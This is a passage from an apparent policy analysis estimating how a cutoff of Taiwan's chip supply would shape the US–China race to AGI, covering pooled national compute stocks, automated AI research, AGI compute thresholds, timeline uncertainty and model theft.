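| Half of the US stock | 18 million | 5 times | 14 months |
| The whole US stock | 36 million | 10 times | 20 months |

Taking half the national stock of AI chips is probably near the practical limit. Taking all of it would shut down AI services that businesses, hospitals and the armed forces relied on, and would destroy the revenue that pays for AI development. Redirecting even half would take time, because the chips are spread over many data centres and Google's need different software from Nvidia's. Scattered chips would suit experiments, or large numbers of AI researchers, better than one very large training run.

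The gain would also come only once. After about a year's worth of growth, the project could add only the new chips that the United States could produce. Progress would probably slow, but it wouldn't stop, because researchers can keep improving models on a fixed amount of compute.

China could also give one project all of its roughly 5 million H100e, which would be more research compute than OpenAI would have in normal times. This is the main way China could take the lead in the first year or two of a cutoff, if the US government didn't redirect American chips. If both governments committed half of their national stocks to a single project, the American project would have 18 million H100e and the Chinese one 2.5 million, returning the ratio to seven to one. So Washington's willingness to redirect chips could matter more at first than any new factory.

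### When AI starts to do its own research

If the cutoff comes about a year before AI can do most AI research by itself, new factories would open too late to matter, and each country would run its automated researchers on the chips it already had. If research speeds up with the square root of compute, because many researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments, a sixfold American lead in compute would make American research about 2.4 times as fast as China's. The square root is only an illustrative assumption, but America's research lead would keep growing as long as more compute made research faster.

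If Taiwan's chips were cut off ten years before AGI, the country that rebuilt its chip production faster would have the advantage. The stock of chips from 2027 would be old and partly broken by the time AGI arrived, and a few good years of production could exceed it. The United States could still rebuild faster, since it would have help from South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, but China would have a much better chance than in a short race.

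How much compute AGI needs matters as much as the date. Suppose AGI needs 14 million H100e for research, four times what OpenAI would have at the start of 2027. The United States could reach that within months by pooling chips it already had, while China, by the earlier estimates, would have no more than 10 million in total at the end of 2028. If AGI needs 56 million, four times as many again, even the entire American stock would be too small. The United States would have 56 million by early 2029 if production outside Taiwan recovered quickly. If that production recovered slowly and Chinese production did very well, both countries would reach 56 million at about the same time, in mid-2032.

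Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all said in 2026 that their models were speeding up their research, according to The Decoder. Rhodium Group calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. These claims are evidence that automation has begun, but they come from companies that gain customers and investors by making them. Businesses still lack reliable ways to measure how much AI raises their productivity. A model that writes most of a researcher's code may also be far from able to choose which experiments are worth running.

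Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are at least as uncertain, and range from 2029 or sooner to decades away. Some of that spread comes from different definitions of AGI. An AI that matches a good office worker could arrive many years before one that can replace a whole research laboratory, and the second matters more for this race. People who run AI companies know more than most about what their systems can do, but they have obvious reasons to be optimistic.

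There is some reason to expect AGI either fairly soon or much later. Epoch AI points out that the leading developers have increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't do for much longer. To keep their compute growing fourfold a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time growth slows, each further increase in compute will take longer.

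A cutoff would bring that slowdown forward, so forecasts that assume normal chip supplies would need to change. Someone who expected AGI in 2029 because of growing compute should expect it later if Taiwan's chips stopped in 2027. The delay would give China more time to build chip factories, which is the best reason to doubt that the larger American stock of chips would decide the race. Someone who expected AGI in 2029 because of better algorithms would have less reason to change the date and more reason to think the United States would reach AGI first.

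China could also catch up by stealing an American model. If Chinese spies copied one that could do AI research, the United States would immediately lose the months of head start that its compute had given it. It would still have more chips than China, so it could run more copies of the model as researchers, but it would have to rebuild its lead.
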